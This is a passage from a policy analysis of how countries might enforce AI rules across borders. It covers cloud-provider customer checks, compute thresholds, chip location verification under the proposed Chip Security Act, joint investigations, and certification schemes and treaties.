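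| Closing the market | The company wants the market and the regulator can keep it out | Anyone who downloads open weights; other users lose the product |
| Duties on the headquarters | The home government is willing to enforce them | A company that moves its headquarters; other countries have no say |

Most countries can at least act against local businesses that use foreign AI, as the Dutch regulator threatened to do with Clearview's customers. Hacker and colleagues expect this to work better than regulating large platforms has, because many small companies will adapt AI models and few will be powerful enough to resist. Companies that obey the rules also have a reason to report competitors that don't. The argument weakens if a few large companies end up selling most AI applications.

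Payment firms, like app stores, usually have a local business to protect. A regulator that cut off payments would have hurt OpenAI in 2023, when it was selling ChatGPT subscriptions in Italy, but not DeepSeek, whose app was free.

A regulator that can close its market gains most by acting before the product arrives. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring developers to get government approval before a very large training run and again before selling the model, much as American aircraft makers need approval for a new type of plane. If applied to a foreign developer, the second requirement would make the company bring its evidence to the regulator. It would not stop a developer from using an unapproved model internally, as the proposal acknowledges.

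Duties on a developer's headquarters, like the headquarters test in the November 2026 chip rule, are the hardest to avoid by splitting a pipeline. But only a few countries are home to leading developers, and other countries have to rely on those governments.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

None of these measures lets a regulator see what is happening in a data centre abroad. The company that runs the data centre knows more, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving it legal duties similar to a bank's. It would have to check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to build or run the most advanced models, keep records on them and report suspicious activity. It would also have to protect those models from theft and cut off customers who broke the rules.

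How much a cloud company can see depends on the kind of information.

| Information | Do cloud companies collect it? | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Who is renting | Often |
| Number of chips and hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the job looks like training | Yes, but it makes the job less efficient |
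| Activity inside each chip | Some do | The same, more precisely | Yes, at a similar cost |
| The customer's code and data | No | Which data the model trained on, which tests it passed | Not applicable |

A customer who rents 2,000 H100s for 90 days could do about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations at the chips' peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which is above the EU's threshold. If measurements show that the chips ran at 40% of peak, the total is about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below it. A cloud company can therefore use billing records to identify customers who might have crossed a threshold, and measurements from the machines to help rule some of them out.

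It also has to distinguish training a model from running one. During a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite software that identified types of AI job from such signals with 95% accuracy on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that real data centres are more varied and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were reportable training runs, a 5% error rate would wrongly flag about 50 of the others. The plan therefore combines automatic checks with the customer's declaration of what the job is for, and the cloud company investigates when the two don't match.

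The cloud company would keep most of the records unless a regulator had legal authority to demand them. The company would report very large training runs and suspected violations without being asked. A regulator could also bar the company from starting a large run until the developer proved it had notified the government.

The cloud company still couldn't verify what data a model was trained on without looking at the customer's files, which customers would not accept. "Confidential computing" might solve this. A protected area of the chip processes the data and issues a proof about the job without revealing anything else. Nvidia's H100 has such an area, but as of 2024 nobody had shown that it could support these proofs in commercial use.

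Splitting a training run between several cloud companies is harder to detect than splitting it between one company's data centres. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies should record how fast a customer computes as well as how much, because a customer who trains at a very high rate for a short time may be finishing the run elsewhere. They also want the companies to share information without exposing trade secrets, though this sharing could raise problems under competition law.

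They add that splitting is less practical if the threshold is just above the compute used for the largest existing models. The next generation typically needs ten times as much compute, so a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold. This argument works for a run of 10²⁷ operations and a threshold of 10²⁶, but three ordinary hosts could share a run slightly above the EU's much lower threshold.

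The plan is also weaker when the developer owns the data centre. Google and Meta would report on themselves, and a cloud company with a large stake in a developer has a similar conflict of interest. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly licences for cloud companies.

Customers could also move to a country without such rules. Heim and colleagues accept that one country acting alone could drive away its cloud companies' business and the risky projects it most wants to watch. They propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and reviews how well countries apply them. The United States and its allies could refuse to export advanced chips to countries that didn't join. A country outside the body could still attract business with lenient rules, but it would have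 trouble getting enough chips to fill its data centres. The threat of withholding chips will become less effective as Chinese chips improve. Heim and colleagues also leave the international law largely unexplored.

### The American customer-identification rule

The United States has proposed part of this scheme. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) published a draft rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers when they open an account and while they keep it. The companies' foreign resellers would have to do the same, and the government could restrict access for people who used the service for cyberattacks. Cloud companies would also have to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with such attacks.

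The draft covered every foreign customer, not just those renting thousands of chips. Heim and colleagues note that critics considered such a broad check ineffective against hackers, bad for privacy and harmful to American companies' competitiveness. The check would probably be hardest on small companies, which have fewer staff to review documents. Most members of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition are small or medium-sized, according to its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

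AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), which is based on a copy from March 2025. No final version appears to have followed. The draft relied on Executive Orders 13984 and 14110. The revocation of 14110 weakened the basis for reporting training runs more than for the identity checks.

The November 2026 chip rule revives the identity checks but uses them only to find large Chinese customers. It doesn't require cloud companies to measure training runs or report them to a safety regulator. Neither rule covers an American developer renting chips in the United States, although Heim and colleagues wanted checks on domestic customers too.

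### Checking where chips are

Regulators could also check the location of the chips themselves. In the most demanding method, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. A secret key in the chip signs the answer, so that another machine can't reply in its place. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which gives an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

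A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster. A late answer therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some check of this kind on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

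The department could choose a weaker method than timed replies. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company statements as alternatives. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the bill mentions "periodic" inspections but doesn't require surprise visits. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism is sound, because an operator with advance notice can move or borrow chips before inspectors arrive.

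The industry has given mixed accounts of whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could meet them. The representatives did not put this in writing, and Nvidia had not publicly confirmed it.

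The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location feature could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location checks protect privacy and would let officials approve more exports with less fear of smuggling. The security risk depends on the design, because a chip that only signs a reply gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that accepts remote commands.

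The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed including a group of chip bills in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate has separately passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to a May announcement from Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

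Location checks would help against smuggling but not against rentals such as INF Tech's, in which the chips stay where their owner says they are. An informant at the operator or its customer might reveal who was using them.

### Joint investigations and shared evidence

Authorities in different countries can investigate a company together, each contributing the evidence it can obtain. The British and Australian privacy authorities opened a joint investigation of Clearview in 2020. In 2021 Australia ordered the company to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it had, and Britain fined it in 2022. The joint investigation saved the authorities from gathering the same facts twice, but each had to apply its own law, and neither gained any power in New York, where Clearview is based.

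Regulators can achieve more together when one of them has stronger powers. Britain and Canada jointly investigated a data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe. In June 2025, the British authority fined the company £2.31 million, which Canada's privacy commissioner had no power to do. In a split AI pipeline, the country with the data centre could similarly obtain the chip records while the country with the headquarters interviewed the staff.

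Governments are often reluctant to share such evidence because it may reveal trade secrets or intelligence sources. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest learning from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The IAEA began using governments' intelligence after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. To protect the sources, it gave only a few staff access to the material, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. It also kept the ability to check for itself what governments told it. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that these safeguards led governments to share more, but they still expect countries with leading developers to withhold some information that others need.

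Regulators could also accept each other's audits, which would save developers from repeating the same tests and give small countries findings they couldn't produce themselves. Regulators would have to agree on what an audit must cover. If one country's auditors only query the model and another's inspect its weights and training logs, the second country would lower its standard by accepting the first's audits.

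Common technical standards are one way to reach that agreement. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a company that follows recognised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. Hacker and colleagues recommend that countries without leading developers form coalitions in the bodies that write standards, where each national member usually has one vote. A small country may have more influence there than it would by passing a law it can't enforce abroad. But large companies can send many more experts to the meetings, so members with the same number of votes may still differ in influence.

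### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose a more ambitious arrangement, in which a new International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country had adopted minimum rules for AI and was enforcing them. Participating countries would ban imports of products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

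As an example of the rules, they suggest three kinds of licence:

- for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations;
- for companies that train large models;
- for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers.

The figures date from 2023 and would need updating. Even the open Marin project would have needed a licence for its training run, but a data centre with the 760 H100s in the earlier example would not. Trager and colleagues recognise that developers could split a run between smaller sites, and suggest that regulators consider the distance and connections between clusters.

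Certification would remove much of the gain from splitting because the import ban would cover the whole supply chain. Suppose Kestrel, the hypothetical developer, has its headquarters in certified country A and sells through a partner in certified country C, but trains its next model in uncertified country B to avoid safety checks. Under most current laws, C would have to show that the model or its seller had broken C's rules. Under the certification plan, C could refuse the model just because Kestrel had trained it in B. Kestrel would lose its customers in every participating country, and B would lose the data centre business it had hoped to attract, which would give B a reason to adopt the minimum rules.

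Countries could still compete by being lenient above that minimum. A developer might conceal where it trained a model, and customs officers can't tell by inspecting a downloaded file. C would need audited training records, so the plan depends on solving some of the evidence problems that splitting creates.

Small countries wouldn't have to build their own expert regulator, because the organisation could monitor companies at their request. The plan borrows this from international aviation. When an audit found serious safety problems in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from several countries went there to help fix them. The organisation would judge each country's results as well as its laws, as the FATF does, to stop countries from passing strict rules and then ignoring them.

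The plan could make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification. Each country would normally like others to bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this condition, a country that failed to enforce the bans would risk losing its own access to the shared market. Trager and colleagues accept that this stronger version would be harder to launch. They also warn that if one important market left, others could follow.

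A large country that refused to join could do considerable damage. China, for example, could sell AI to its own population and to other uncertified countries, and supply them with Chinese chips. A developer in an uncertified country could also publish a model's weights, and no import ban could reliably keep people from downloading them. The plan would work best against a country such as B, which has little AI business of its own and needs foreign chips and customers. It would work much less well against a country with both a large market and its own chip industry.

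### Treaty proposals and official steps

Trager and colleagues think a group of countries could begin without a treaty, as some existing international bodies did. Belfield proposes a more formal system modelled on nuclear agreements. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules and help countries share the benefits of AI. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that followed the agency's rules could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would start with a registry giving each chip a unique identity, then add records of every sale, random audits and security features in the chips.

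The comparison with nuclear materials is partly encouraging. Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each controlled good in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the nuclear system took decades to build, and advances in distributed training or algorithmic efficiency would weaken a system based on chips.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty that would require close oversight of any model above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise audits and could pause development if the risks were too high. The American and British institutes have already worked together to test OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. OpenAI agreed to those tests, but the treaty would need governments to let other countries'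 experts help decide whether one of their own companies could continue developing a model.

Governments have so far agreed to much less. The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all signed that day. It sets out principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves countries to enforce them and creates no international inspectors. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel and the dialogue can help countries agree about the risks, but neither has the power to inspect data centres or restrict trade.

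### Objections to shared enforcement

International rules can put companies under conflicting duties. If the United States made Amazon report on a German customer, for example, the report might breach European privacy law. EU judges have struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that the cloud company could instead report to the customer's own government, which would then share what was necessary. That could work between allies, but it wouldn't have helped the European Commission get Nuctech's emails, because the Chinese government itself forbade their disclosure.

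Another concern is surveillance, because intelligence services could use records collected for AI safety. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist intelligence work, and American orders in 2022 for access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They reply that their plan covers a small number of corporate customers and requires technical records, not the contents of files. Confidential computing would also help, because a cloud company can't hand over data it can't read. This answers the objection fairly well for their narrow plan, but not for a rule like the American draft, which would have required identifying every foreign customer.

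Countries may also see certification as an attack on their sovereignty. The plan by Trager and colleagues partly avoids this by leaving inspections and penalties to each country's own regulator and allowing different laws as long as they meet the minimum. Joining would be voluntary, but a country that depended on exports to members would have little real choice, which would strengthen its claim to a say in the standards. Trager and colleagues want the governing board to include countries with and without leading developers.

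A powerful country is likely to retaliate if the rules threaten its companies. An import ban on AI from uncertified countries would go further than the European rules that provoked the United States or the chip controls that provoked China. A group of countries can resist such pressure better than one country can. But if the United States stayed outside the group, members would be banning products from the country that supplies most of their advanced chips, which European governments would probably hesitate to do. The plan therefore needs American support, or at least tolerance, from the start.

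That gives the countries that control the chips a great deal of power. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Supporters of certification can answer that published standards would be fairer than permits granted at one government's discretion, since a country refused chips would know what it had to change. However, Trager and colleagues expect that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips. Malaysia could meet every standard and still be refused, unless the United States also agreed to limit its discretion.
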